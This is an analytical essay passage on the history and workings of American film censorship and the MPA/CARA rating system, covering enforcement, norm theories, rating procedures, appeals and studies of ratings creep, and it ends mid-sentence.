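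The threat of censorship then weakened. New York had banned *The Miracle*, an Italian film about a peasant woman who believes she is carrying a holy child, as sacrilegious. In *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed its 1915 ruling and held that the First Amendment protects films. States could still censor obscenity, but they had lost much of their freedom to ban whatever offended them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court also required censors to act quickly and to prove their case before a judge. The studios had accepted Breen's control largely to avoid government censorship, which they now had much less reason to fear.

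In 1953 the director Otto Preminger showed that a Hollywood film could succeed without a seal. Breen's office refused one to his comedy *The Moon Is Blue*, and the Legion of Decency condemned the film, but it made a profit. Two years later Preminger released *The Man with the Golden Arm* without approval, and Frank Sinatra received an Oscar nomination for playing its heroin-addicted hero. Studios had good reason to pay attention to Preminger's success, because they were also losing audiences to television and to foreign films that treated sex more frankly.

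Geoffrey Shurlock, who replaced Breen in 1954, tried to preserve the Code by loosening it. A 1956 revision removed the flat bans on several subjects, including illegal drugs, abortion and kidnapping. But he still had to refuse films that broke the remaining rules, and his superiors stopped supporting him. In 1965 he denied a seal to *The Pawnbroker*, a drama about a Holocaust survivor, because it contained nudity, and the trade body's board overruled him. The board overruled him again in 1966 over the language in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*

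The Code's rules failed over the same period as its enforcers lost their power, so the two are easy to confuse, but the events of 1934 help to separate them. The Code's wording was much the same before and after that summer, yet studios became far more obedient once Breen could keep their films out of cinemas, so any faults in the wording did not prevent compliance. Similarly, Preminger's success in 1953 shows mainly that refusing a film a seal no longer did it much harm, a problem that a better-written Code would also have had.

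*The Pawnbroker* is better evidence against the rules themselves. The board was free to support Shurlock, but its members apparently no longer thought that a ban on nudity should apply to a serious film about the Holocaust. Commercial interest may also have influenced them. Each exception made the next refusal harder to defend, since any producer could now argue that their film was serious too. The Code had also enforced some values that the country was abandoning. Until 1956, for example, it forbade films about interracial relationships.

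### From approving films to classifying them

Jack Valenti, a former aide to President Lyndon Johnson, became head of the trade body in 1966. Nearly forty years later, he gave his account of what followed in the Los Angeles Times' *Rated PG (pretty good)*. One of his first tasks was to discuss the dialogue of *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* with Jack Warner, which took several hours. They agreed to remove the word "screw" and keep "hump the hostess". Valenti thought it was silly for two grown men to discuss such things. Later that year he had to deal with *Blow-Up*, in which two naked women run from room to room, and he decided to get rid of the Code.

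Part of the Code's replacement, the advisory label, already existed. *Virginia Woolf* was released with a label about its language and themes, which the Austin Film Society's *50 Years Ago Today* (2016) describes as improvised. The year the film came out, the studios relaxed the Code and let Shurlock's office mark some films "suggested for mature audiences", according to *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*. The original Code had required every film to suit everyone, but with a label the office could approve a film for adults without claiming that it was fit for children.

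Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions of April 22, 1968 made the question more urgent. In one, *Ginsberg v. New York*, the owner of a Long Island luncheonette had sold magazines with pictures of nude women to a 16-year-old boy. The magazines were not obscene for adults, but New York had made it a crime to sell such material to anyone under 17. The Court upheld the law, so a state could define obscenity more broadly for children than for adults.

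The other case, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968), was about the film *Viva Maria*. A board created by Dallas had classified it as "not suitable for young persons", meaning people under 16. Under the city's ordinance, a film was unsuitable if, among other things, it portrayed violence or sexual promiscuity in a way likely to encourage young people to imitate it. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by eight votes to one. The justices thought its wording was so vague that it gave the censors a "roving commission". The city argued that it was only classifying films, to protect children, but the justices held that this did not excuse the vagueness.

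These decisions left cities a legal way to classify films. *Ginsberg* allowed them to protect children from material that adults could have, and *Interstate Circuit* required them to use more precise criteria. Valenti believed that as many as forty local boards were preparing to classify films, and there was talk in the Senate of a national system. Piepenburg suspects that fear of government, more than artistic freedom or changing tastes, was the main reason for the ratings. The timing only partly supports this. Valenti had turned against the Code in 1966, so the two decisions may explain why he acted so quickly in 1968, but not why he wanted a change.

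The ratings began on November 1, 1968, with four categories: G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for films that people under 16 could see only with a parent or guardian, and X for films that they could not see at all. The trade body later raised the age limits and replaced some of the letters. The new reviewers decided which part of the public should see a film without a warning or restriction, whereas Shurlock's staff had decided whether it should reach the public at all.

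Some of the old system carried over into the new one. Digital History's *Motion Pictures Rating System (1968)* reproduces part of the founding document, which still contained a list of production standards. The list ruled out "undue profanity" and detailed, protracted brutality, and an X-rated film could not receive the Code's seal. According to *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019), the men who ran the new office had previously enforced the Code. Producers still consulted them about cuts, because an X rating was estimated to reduce attendance by 50% and an R by 20%.

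Valenti had told directors and writers that he wanted to "free the screen". The ratings let a studio release a film that the reviewers disliked, so film-makers could keep a scene and accept a stricter rating, a choice the old system had denied them. But a director whose contract required an R could still lose a scene.

### What made a voluntary system hold

Valenti always insisted that the ratings were voluntary, and legally they were, since no law required a film to have one. But the large studios had bound themselves through their trade body, whose members must submit every film they plan to release in American cinemas and accept its rating, although they may edit the film or appeal first. This rule covered most of the films that people wanted to see.

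Valenti approached cinema owners before the directors, the writers or the churches, and made the owners partners in the system. By 1981, about 85% of cinemas belonged to the National Association of Theatre Owners, whose members would not show unrated films, according to a newspaper report that Piepenburg cites. The studios no longer owned the cinemas, but the cinemas had their own reasons to cooperate. They faced angry parents in person, and when the police arrested someone for showing an obscene film, it was usually the cinema manager.

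The designers also discouraged distributors from staying outside the system. Under the 1968 plan, distributors who did not belong to the trade body and did not want a rating were to label their own films X, the worst rating a film could receive. But anyone could use the X without permission, and pornographers adopted it as an advertisement, which made it even less appealing to everyone else.

The threat of local censorship helped to sustain this arrangement. Maryland kept its state censorship board until 1981. Dallas kept its classification board until 1993, and MPAA reports that a lobbyist for the trade body spent almost a year there fighting attempts to save it. Fear of censorship may have been necessary to start the ratings system, but it does not explain well why studios still use it decades after both boards closed. By the 1990s, parents knew the letters, newspapers printed them and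 cinemas had built their policies around them, so a studio that left would have had to explain itself to all three.

Getting studios to submit films for rating is easier than getting cinemas to turn teenagers away. A studio can hardly hide an unrated film from its competitors, but a clerk who sells one ticket to a 15-year-old will probably never be caught. After two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians blamed violent films, and cinema owners promised to ask young people for photo identification. The following year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began checking by sending 13- to 16-year-olds to cinemas without a parent to try to buy tickets for R-rated films.

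| Survey | Underage shoppers who could buy an R-rated ticket |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 46% |
| 2001 | 48% |
| 2003 | 36% |
| 2008 | 35% |
| 2009 | 28% |
| 2010–11 | 33% |
| 2012 | 24% |

The share roughly halved in twelve years, although not steadily. The FTC found that the rise between 2009 and 2010–11 was too small to be statistically significant. In a survey of about 250 visits, chance alone could easily move a result by six percentage points in either direction.

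Cinema chains differed widely. In 2008, National Amusements sold tickets to 13% of the shoppers and Kerasotes to 80% (FTC, 2008), but each figure came from only 15 visits, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In the 2010–11 survey, the next with published figures for individual chains, National Amusements sold to 45% of 11 shoppers. The results for AMC, one of the largest chains, are more reliable. It sold to 20% of 35 shoppers in 2008, 11% of 38 in 2010–11 and, the FTC reported, 5% in 2012.

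These surveys probably overstate how well cinemas kept teenagers out of restricted films. The FTC counted only ticket sales, and a 15-year-old can buy a ticket to a PG-13 film and walk into a different screen. The surveys also don't cover the first thirty years of the ratings. When the agency started counting, nearly half the shoppers could buy a ticket to a restricted film, even though cinema owners had been partners in the system since 1968. DVD retailers were not partners, and in 2003 they sold R-rated films to 81% of the shoppers. By 2012 this had fallen to 30%. Public promises and regular inspections seem to have prevented many sales that the rating alone had not.

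### How this fits theories of norms

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of how people can keep to a pattern that nobody enforces. One example in *Convention* (1969) is a telephone call that gets cut off. If both people call back, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Either person can call back, as long as the other waits. Lewis calls a regularity a convention when nearly everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if they do. There must also be another regularity that would have worked, and all this must be common knowledge.

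Lewis's theory explains why everyone uses the same rating letters. G and R could have been 1 and 3, but once parents had learned the letters, no studio would gain by inventing its own. The theory doesn't explain why a cinema would enforce the ratings, because a cinema that turns a teenager away loses money whether or not other cinemas do the same.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri discussed cases of this second kind in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She argued that people follow a social norm when they believe both that enough other people follow it and that enough others expect them to, and may punish them if they don't. Someone who stops believing either may stop complying, even if their opinion of the norm has not changed.

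An invented example shows the effect these expectations can have. Suppose a town has two cinemas. Each would gain 4 units by selling R-rated tickets to teenagers, but both lose 3 units for each cinema that does so, because it brings the town closer to a censorship law. If only one sells, it ends up with 4 − 3 = 1 and the other with −3. If both sell, each ends up with 4 − 6 = −2. Now suppose there is also a norm, so that a cinema that sells alone loses 2 more units through bad publicity.

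| One cinema's choice | Result if the other refuses | Result if the other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −3 |
| Sell, without a norm | 1 | −2 |
| Sell, with a norm | −1 | −2 |

Without the norm, each cinema does better by selling, no matter what the other does, so both sell and end up worse off than if both had refused. The norm makes refusing the better choice, but only while the other cinema also refuses. Such a norm can last for years and then collapse quickly once people see others breaking it.

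*The Moon Is Blue* may have had this effect on the Code. After 1953, producers knew that a film could succeed without a seal, and they could see that others knew it too. The FTC's surveys may have had the opposite effect, since the agency published results for named chains and a manager could see that competitors were refusing more teenagers. But neither case proves Bicchieri right. Cinemas may have refused more teenagers because they feared a new law after Columbine, in which case their expectations of one another would have mattered much less.

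In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the international relations scholars Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms such as the laws of war and women's right to vote spread between states. First, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some states to adopt a new norm. The tipping point usually comes when about a third have adopted it, and others then follow quickly because they want to be accepted. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop thinking of it as a choice.

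Valenti fits the role of norm entrepreneur well. He had a cause, an organisation behind him and months of meetings with people who had to be persuaded. But the trade bodies committed their members more or less at once, so the norm did not spread gradually from a few studios to a third of them and then to the rest. The Code fits the sequence even less well. Studios adopted it in 1930 while many producers sneered at it, Breen forced them to obey in 1934, and they came to take it for granted only after years of enforcement, without having been persuaded first.

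These histories cannot show how large a minority has to be to change a norm, because too much else was happening. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, a computer paired participants and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody could see the whole group's choices, but each group eventually settled on one name.

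The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. Each group had 20 to 30 members, of whom roughly 15% to 35% were confederates. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about 25% of the group, but once they reached about 25%, between 72% and 100% of the group adopted the new name. In one comparison, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

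In the researchers' model, the 25% figure varies with, among other things, how many past encounters people take into account. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, while a studio that cuts a scene or a cinema that turns away a customer loses money. Hollywood also had few members, and they were very unequal. One distributor with a successful film did more to undermine the Code than a quarter of the small producers could have. Still, the experiment makes it more believable that a norm can look secure until shortly before it fails.

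*Experimental Evidence for Scale-Induced Category Convergence across Populations* (2021), by Douglas Guilbeault, Andrea Baronchelli and Centola, is closer to film classification than Centola's experiment on replacing one arbitrary name with another. It tested whether separate groups would divide the same ambiguous material in the same way. The researchers showed 1,480 people inkblot-like shapes from a continuous series with no obvious boundaries. Some people labelled the shapes alone. Others worked in groups of 2 to 50, switching partners and earning money when one partner could identify a shape from the other's label.

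People working alone and in small groups produced very different sets of categories, but groups of 50 produced very similar ones despite having no contact with one another. The researchers think an unusual label can catch on in a small group because one or two people happen to use it early, whereas in a large group, many people independently think of the more obvious labels, and these gain enough support to push out the rest.

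The early censorship boards look somewhat like the small groups in this experiment. Each had a few members, and together the boards objected to storks, chimpanzees and the tango. But the boards answered to different voters, so some of their disagreements may have been real differences of opinion about what children should see. The participants in the experiment also invented their own categories, whereas film raters assign each film one of a fixed set of letters. Large groups may settle on similar categories and still disagree about a film on the border between two.

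## How the ratings board decides a film

In the United States, a small group of parents employed by CARA in Los Angeles settles such borderline cases. They watch two or three films a day. The MPA and the cinema owners' association, now called Cinema United, jointly publish the rules for this work. The latest version dates from July 2020.

### Who the raters are

Raters must have a child between 5 and 15 when they join, and may not have any other connection to the entertainment industry. They can serve for up to seven years, but must leave once all their children have turned 21. The MPAA reported that the board had nine members from six states in 2018. They included a chiropractor and a special education assistant. Joan Graves, the chair at the time, found raters through referrals and at school parents' meetings and hair salons.

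The limits make sense because someone whose children grew up ten years ago may not know what worries the parents of a twelve-year-old now. But the limits don't apply to the chair or to the senior raters, who lead the discussions. Mario Moogan, one of two senior raters listed in CARA's *Who we are*, joined in 2012 and became a senior rater in 2017. The board's memory of past decisions probably depends on a few long-serving people like him.

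Raters also become less typical of parents the longer they serve, because few parents see several hundred films a year. When a producer submits several versions of the same film, the rules let the chair space out the screenings to prevent "diminished sensitivity" to its content, but they have no similar provision for the effects of watching violent films for seven years.

### Predicting what other parents think

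CARA asks raters which rating most American parents would think suitable for a film, not whether they would let their own children see it. A rater who finds a brief nude scene harmless should still vote for an R if she believes most parents would want one. Two raters with opposite values can therefore agree on a rating without giving up those values, as long as both know what other parents think.

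Jurors in an obscenity trial have a similar task, since they are supposed to speak for the average person. But most jurors do this once and never learn whether they were right. Raters do it hundreds of times a year, and CARA regularly surveys parents, so raters have a chance to correct their mistakes.

The two questions are hard to keep apart in practice. According to CARA, raters start by asking themselves what they would need to know about a film before showing it to their own child. That question concerns the rater's own worries, so a rater who starts there may adjust too little for parents who worry about other things.

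Surveys of parents offer a partial check on the ratings. CARA's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026) reports a research firm's survey of 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16. Of these, 83% agreed that the ratings were accurate, and 85% had not seen a film in the past year that they thought had the wrong rating. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because nearly all parents look up a film's rating when they are considering it for a child, and many may have learned what PG-13 means from the films that carry it.

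A better test would have parents rate films without knowing what the raters had decided. A 2018 survey for the trade body came closer by asking parents to rate 15 written descriptions of imaginary films. On average, they began to choose an R at about three uses of the F-word. But 68% of parents in the survey thought the word should not appear in PG-13 films at all.

The 2026 survey has a similar inconsistency. When CARA asked which ratings would suit a film containing the F-word, 43% of parents accepted PG-13, but only 29% called the word appropriate when asked about its use in a PG-13 film. Most parents objected either way, but the majority was larger for the second question. Parents may also be stricter about a word on a list than about the same word in a film they are enjoying. Raters have to predict how parents will react to the film, which these surveys do not measure directly.

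### From screening to rating

A producer sends CARA the finished film and pays a fee that rises with the film's budget. The fee can be $27,000 for a film that cost more than $75 million, according to CARA's *Submit a film*. Some producers ask for advice while still writing the script, but the advice does not bind the raters, who decide only after seeing the completed film.

The raters watch the whole film together. Immediately afterwards, before any discussion, each rater votes for a rating on an iPad. A senior rater announces the result and leads a discussion in which the raters explain their votes and how strongly they feel about them. They then decide the rating by simple majority, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQs*, and the chair breaks any tie. Each rater also lists on a final ballot the content that made the rating necessary.

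The chair or a senior rater uses these ballots to write the rating descriptor, the short explanation printed beside the letter. The raters gave *Twister* a PG-13 for "intense depiction of very bad weather". Every rating except G comes with a descriptor, but it covers only content strong enough for that rating. A film with an R for "sexual content" may also have swearing that would earn a PG-13 by itself. The descriptor will not mention the swearing, so a parent who cares mainly about that will have to look elsewhere.

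The producer can accept the rating, appeal it, or cut the film and resubmit it at no extra cost. Companies outside the MPA can also release the film unrated. If the producer wants a milder rating, the senior rater explains what would have to change. A producer who ignores this advice usually just keeps the stricter rating. Joseph Breen's staff gave similar advice under the Production Code, but producers who ignored it could lose access to most cinemas.

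### Fixed triggers and the two-thirds vote

Most of the board's work is open-ended, but a few kinds of content set a minimum rating:

| Content | Lowest rating allowed |
|---|---|
| Brief nudity | PG |
| More than brief nudity | PG-13 |
| Any drug use | PG-13 |
| One of the "harsher sexually-derived words", as an expletive | PG-13 |
| More than one such expletive | R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise |
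| One such word in a sexual sense | R, unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise |

The rules also prevent a film's theme alone from raising its rating above PG-13. A drama about suicide or incest gets an R only if the raters object to something it depicts. The rules set no fixed point at which violence raises a rating, so raters judge it case by case.

The triggers don't always match what parents object to most. Parents in the 2026 survey were less willing to accept the N-word in a PG-13 film (31%) than the F-word (43%). The trigger covers only sexual words, so raters must judge the N-word in context. A rule may have been harder to write for racist language than for sexual swearing, because a film about slavery and a crude comedy can use such language very differently.

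Suppose nine raters watch a film with two such expletives and nothing else stronger than PG-13. Under the rule, it gets an R. But one expletive is mumbled under loud music and the other comes from a frightened soldier, and some raters think most parents would accept a PG-13. They can call for a special vote. A PG-13 then needs six of the nine votes. If only five raters agree, the film keeps its R, although five votes would have been enough to decide the rating of a film without the expletives.

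This makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of correctly predicting what most parents would accept, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that the panel as a whole gets the film wrong is then:

| What most parents would accept | Five votes needed for PG-13 | Six votes needed for PG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| PG-13 | 10% (the film wrongly gets an R) | 27% (the film wrongly gets an R) |
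| Nothing milder than R | 10% (the film wrongly gets a PG-13) | 3% (the film wrongly gets a PG-13) |

The two-thirds requirement is sensible if surprising a parent does much more harm than giving a producer too strict a rating. In practice, the raters discuss the film and have the same training, so their mistakes probably overlap. In that case, nine raters are less reliable than these figures indicate.

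*Bully*, a documentary about bullying in schools, first got an R for its language. In 2012 an edited version with three uses of the F-word got a PG-13. CARA's *The Movie Rating System* (2010) already included the exception for a two-thirds majority of raters, so they presumably used it. Tim Winter of the Parents Television Council, a campaign group, complained that moving from one use to three "essentially removes the yardstick altogether". That overstates the change, because the count still decides the rating when the raters cannot find a two-thirds majority. But a producer can no longer tell from the script alone whether the count will decide a film's rating.

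### Appeals

A strict rating can shrink a film's audience. Some adults avoid R-rated films, and an NC-17, which bars everyone aged 17 or under, makes a film harder to advertise, as Law Journal Newsletters' *The Art of Appealing MPAA Film Ratings* explained. Even so, CARA (2024) reported that producers usually appeal fewer than five of the 500 to 600 ratings it issues each year. This doesn't prove that the other producers think their ratings are right, since many would rather cut a few seconds than risk losing at a hearing.

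Most members of the Appeals Board come from the film business. The MPA's chief executive or a deputy chairs it, and the studios, cinema chains and some independent companies send representatives. Up to four outside organisations may also send people who know what parents want for their children. Each company or organisation has one vote, and members must withdraw if their company has an interest in the film. Members must answer the same question about American parents as the raters did, but they need not be parents themselves.

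The two boards are not fully separate either. The MPA's chairman appoints CARA's chair, with the agreement of the head of the cinema owners' association. CARA's chair or a representative defends ratings before the Appeals Board, which is led by Charles Rivkin, the MPA's current chairman and chief executive.

The members first watch the film. The producer's side and CARA's side then each have 15 minutes to argue and 10 minutes to reply. Neither may mention the film's likely earnings or its ratings in other countries. After answering questions, both sides leave the room, and the members discuss the film and vote by secret ballot.

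A member may vote to overturn a rating only if it was "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the established standards for that rating. So a member who would have chosen PG-13 but can see why the raters chose R should vote to keep the R.

At least nine members must be present, including three from the MPA's side and three from the cinema owners' side. Overturning a rating takes two-thirds of the votes, so if nine members vote, six must agree and four can block the change. If two of the nine represent the same company, only one of them can vote, which leaves eight votes. Six are still needed, so three members can block the change.

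In October 2022 the Appeals Board split evenly over the horror film *Infinity Pool*, so the film kept its NC-17 rating. The appeal would also have failed under a simple majority rule. It was one of five appeals whose results CARA announced between February 2020 and May 2024, and the board kept the original rating in four of them.

The exception was Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City*, whose rating changed from R to PG-13. According to CARA (2023), the R had been for "brief graphic nudity". The new descriptor repeated that phrase and added smoking and "some suggestive material". Both additions were already in the film, too mild to count toward an R but strong enough to mention with a PG-13. CARA's announcement did not explain why the nudity was now acceptable in a PG-13 film.

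Between 1968 and September 2018, producers appealed 428 ratings and won 165 times, or about 39%. That is a high success rate for a test as strict as "clearly erroneous". Producers probably appealed mainly when they had a good case, so the rate is weak evidence about the thousands of ratings they accepted. Still, it suggests that either the raters made some obvious mistakes or the Appeals Board sometimes overturned ratings it merely disliked. Without published reasons, it is hard to tell which happened more often.

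Appeals can also correct only ratings that are too strict. Only a producer or distributor can appeal, and only for the next milder rating. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been rated R can write to CARA but cannot appeal. Yet of the 220 parents in the 2026 survey who had seen a film with what they considered the wrong rating, 72% said the rating was too lenient and 12% said it was too strict. If the Appeals Board occasionally grants a PG-13 by mistake, and raters later use that film as a guide, the PG-13 category may become a little more lenient.

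### Comparing one film with another

Lawyers in obscenity cases could cite earlier decisions, which lower courts had to follow if the meaning was clear enough. Producers appealing a rating can cite earlier films, but the Appeals Board is free to ignore them. The producer must name the films at least three business days before the hearing. CARA can also cite films, and must name them at least two days before the hearing.

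If either side mentions another film, the members receive a standard instruction. It tells them that each film is unique and that they should judge its content in context. Comparisons may help, but members should disregard one if:

- they have not seen the whole of the other film, or do not remember it well enough to judge its rating;
- the other film's content, taken as a whole, was not comparable;
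- the scene may come from a version with a different rating or none;
- most parents' values may fairly be said to have changed since the other film received its rating;
- anything else makes the comparison unreliable or misleading.

Suppose a producer appeals an R for a short nude scene and cites *Asteroid City*. A member who never saw *Asteroid City* must disregard it. A second who has seen it may think its nudity was less prominent in the film as a whole. A third may find the two scenes so similar that the R seems clearly wrong. All three have followed the instruction, and the producer still needs two-thirds of the votes to overturn the R.

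This arrangement gives similar films some claim to similar ratings without making old mistakes permanent. It also lets ratings follow parents' opinions, which a strict system of precedent would make difficult. But nobody has to show that those opinions have changed. A member who dislikes a comparison with a ten-year-old film can assume that parents feel differently now. CARA could reduce this problem by giving members survey results from the year the older film was rated and from the current year, at least for the kinds of content it has asked parents about.

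### Consistency and confidentiality

Several parts of the procedure should help raters treat similar films alike. The chair trains new raters and periodically reviews with all raters what most parents consider suitable. This gives them a common starting point, although it would also spread any mistake in the training to the whole board. Senior raters lead every discussion and can remind newer colleagues how the board treated a similar film. CARA may also keep copies of the films it rates, which lets it check a disputed scene rather than rely on memory.

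In discussion, raters can point out details a colleague missed, such as a half-audible word or a glimpse of drug use. But discussion can also produce agreement for worse reasons, such as deference to a confident senior rater. The early ballots are useful because they record what each rater thought before the discussion. With a few years of these ballots, a researcher could calculate how often raters agreed independently, how often discussion changed the result, and whether raters agreed less about violence than about swearing.

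CARA does not disclose the ballots outside the organisation. It keeps the names of ordinary raters secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that the panel is as varied as CARA describes. Members of the Appeals Board and observers may not discuss the hearings publicly. In 2018 the observers included two representatives of religious groups and one from the Geena Davis Institute on Gender in Media. Observers could watch the vote but could not speak at the hearing. CARA does not always include the vote when it announces an appeal decision. When *The 4:30 Movie* kept its R in 2024, the announcement included neither a vote count nor the reasons for the decision.

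The main argument for this secrecy is that it protects raters from pressure. Graves wanted them to watch a film "like a regular parent", without lobbying from film-makers or campaigns by interest groups. The concern is reasonable, since a single rating can affect a studio's income and raters are ordinary people who will need other jobs within seven years. But the senior raters, who probably have the most influence over the discussions, are publicly named and talk to producers regularly.

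The 2006 documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* attacked the board's structure and lack of transparency. The trade body has admitted that its refusal to discuss individual ratings can leave "a vacuum that results in inaccurate media reports". Rivkin nevertheless called the process "robust, transparent" when the MPA announced the latest survey (MPA, 2026). Anyone can read the rules, but outsiders cannot see how raters apply them to a particular film.

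CARA could disclose more about its decisions while keeping raters' names private. It could publish the number of first votes for each rating, and the Appeals Board could add a paragraph of reasons to each decision. Publishing the votes might encourage more appeals, because a producer who learned that a film had missed a PG-13 by one vote would be tempted to appeal. CARA could avoid this by releasing the figures a year or two later, when most of the films had left cinemas.

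## How film ratings have shifted, and whom they favour

The trade body can move the boundary between two ratings openly by announcing a new category, as it did in 1984 and 1990. The boundary can also move quietly if raters admit films with slightly stronger content to an existing category year after year, which critics call ratings creep. Creep can happen without anyone choosing it, because each new film may look much like the last one the raters let through.

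### The new ratings of 1984 and 1990

Steven Spielberg's *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* opened in May 1984 with a PG rating, although in one scene a priest pulls the heart out of a living man. *Gremlins*, which Spielberg produced, also got a PG that year. Parents complained that the rating had not warned them how violent and dark the two films were. According to Paste's *Rating the MPAA Film Rating System at 50*, Spielberg then lobbied Jack Valenti for a new rating between PG and R. PG-13 was in use before the end of the year.

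The change was quick partly because a PG-13 keeps no one out, so cinemas had nothing new to enforce and studios lost no customers. The new rating also gave parents of young children a way to tell a James Bond film from a milder adventure. Until the mid-1980s the Bond films consistently got a PG, and *Licence to Kill* was the first to get a PG-13, according to Reviewed's *MPAA Study*.

But PG-13 could take in films that would once have been rated R, as well as those that would have been rated PG. Before 1984, raters who thought a film too violent for a PG had to give it an R. Afterwards they could give it a PG-13, and a 13-year-old could see it alone. Much of the argument about ratings creep concerns how many films moved from R to PG-13 in this way.

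The association took much longer to fix the X, an unregistered rating that pornographers had taken over. The X was less damaging at first, and *Midnight Cowboy*, a 1969 drama, won the Academy Award for best picture with one. By 1990 a film company had challenged the ratings in court, in *Miramax v. MPAA*. That year, 22 years after introducing the X, the association replaced it with NC-17.

The NC-17 rating gave serious films for adults a label that pornographers did not use, but it did much less to get those films seen. Paste reports that Blockbuster, then a large chain of video rental shops, would not stock NC-17 films and that most cinema chains declined to show them. The Motion Picture Association's current rules state that NC-17 does not mean "obscene" or "pornographic", but that statement does not oblige cinemas to book the films. The association could rename the category by itself,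 but it could not remove the stigma unless cinemas, shops and newspapers also changed their habits.

The difference in speed also suggests that the system served some filmmakers better than others. A famous director with two popular films got a new category within months, while makers of sexually frank dramas waited two decades for a new label and then found that it worked much like the old one. This could have happened without bias in the association, since many parents had seen *Temple of Doom* and few studios had an X-rated film to worry about.

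### Measuring ratings creep

In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health published a study of ratings creep that compared the ratings of films released between 1992 and 2003 with content descriptions from two independent websites, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It! According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004), they found that violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

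Thompson and Yokota's sample was large, at 1,906 films, and some of the comparisons are striking. *The Santa Clause* got a PG in 1994. Esensten reported in *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* that its 2002 sequel got a G despite having more sex and violence. The study's weak point is its reliance on websites whose reviewers presumably knew when each film came out and how CARA had rated it. If the reviewers became more thorough over the years, they would have recorded more violence even if the films had not become more violent. If they instead got used to violence, the real increase was larger than the one Thompson and Yokota found.

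Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, avoided this problem by having films coded specially for research. They sampled 855 films, half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2006. They found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. Explicit sex increased only in R-rated films, whereas films whose violence would once have received an R increasingly got a PG-13. The PG-13 films of 2001 to 2006 were significantly more violent than the R-rated films of 1977 to 1984.

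That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because raters also give films an R for swearing, sex and drugs, so the average R-rated film of 1980 may not have been very violent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Under MPAA's Rating System, PG-13 Movies Contain Increasingly Violent Content* (2010) contrasts *Mission: Impossible 2*, a PG-13 film, with *48 Hrs.*, an R-rated film whose violence was less explicit. But *48 Hrs.* has so much swearing that it would get an R today under the expletive rule even without any violence. A fairer comparison would use only films that got an R for violence. CARA has printed reasons beside its ratings only since 1990, so researchers would have to infer them for earlier films.

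The two studies also disagree about sex in PG-13 films, although both found that violence increased. Thompson and Yokota looked at many more films, including unpopular ones, while Nalkur and colleagues measured how explicit the content was. PG-13 films may have gained more innuendo and bedroom scenes without becoming more explicit. A smaller 2011 study, whose abstract appears on the website Mormonr, supports Nalkur and colleagues' finding. It compared 45 PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 and found significantly more violence in the later years, but no similar increase in other adult content.

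### Counting gunshots

Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues made the most careful count in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013). They extended the same kind of sample to 2012, which brought it to 945 films, and looked for gun violence in those released since 1985. Gun violence meant a character firing a hand-held weapon and hitting a living target. Energy beams counted as well as bullets, but cannons, hunting and target practice did not. The coders did not know a film's rating or year. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

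The researchers divided each film into five-minute segments and counted those with gun violence. R-rated films averaged 2.15 such segments an hour, with no trend over time. G and PG films averaged 1.26, and their rate declined slightly. The rate in PG-13 films rose from zero in 1985 and 1986, matched or exceeded the rate in R-rated films from 2009 on, and was above the R-rated average in 2012.

The size of the rise is uncertain. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013) reports that gun violence in these films more than tripled. A later release, the Annenberg School for Communication's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*, reports that it more than doubled over the same period. Neither multiple means much if the count started at zero. The yearly figures are also unsteady because the sample has only 166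 PG-13 films and 119 R-rated ones over 28 years, or about six and four a year. A couple of war films could change the result for 2012. The long-term rise is more reliable, and when the researchers added films from 2013 to 2015, they found it had continued.

A higher count does not prove that the raters broke their own rules, which allow a great deal of shooting in a PG-13 film if it is unrealistic. Bushman's coders gave a bloodless laser battle the same weight as a realistic murder, which many parents would not do. The count shows that PG-13 films changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change matters.

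Some of the change may also have come from the studios rather than the raters. Even if the limit stayed the same, PG-13 films could become more violent on average if studios made more films close to it. Violence was increasing in films generally. In a 2024 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Babak Fotouhi and colleagues searched the dialogue of 166,534 films from 1970 to 2020 for murderous verbs such as "kill" and "murder". The Computational Social Science Lab explains that they counted only active uses, such as "She killed X", and left out questions and denials. Such language became more common, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*. The study covers far more films than the others, but it measures what characters say and does not test how raters responded.

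Still, Bushman's count has an advantage over the raters' judgement because it applied the same definition of gun violence to films from 1985 and 2012. A panel that compares new films mainly with recent ones has no equally stable standard for checking its ratings.

### How small steps add up

A simple model shows how far a panel could drift without making any decision that looked unreasonable. Suppose the strongest film that raters will allow in PG-13 has 100 units of violence. They compare each borderline film with the last one they admitted and accept it if it is no more than 1% stronger. Producers use the whole allowance every time. After *n* borderline films, the limit is

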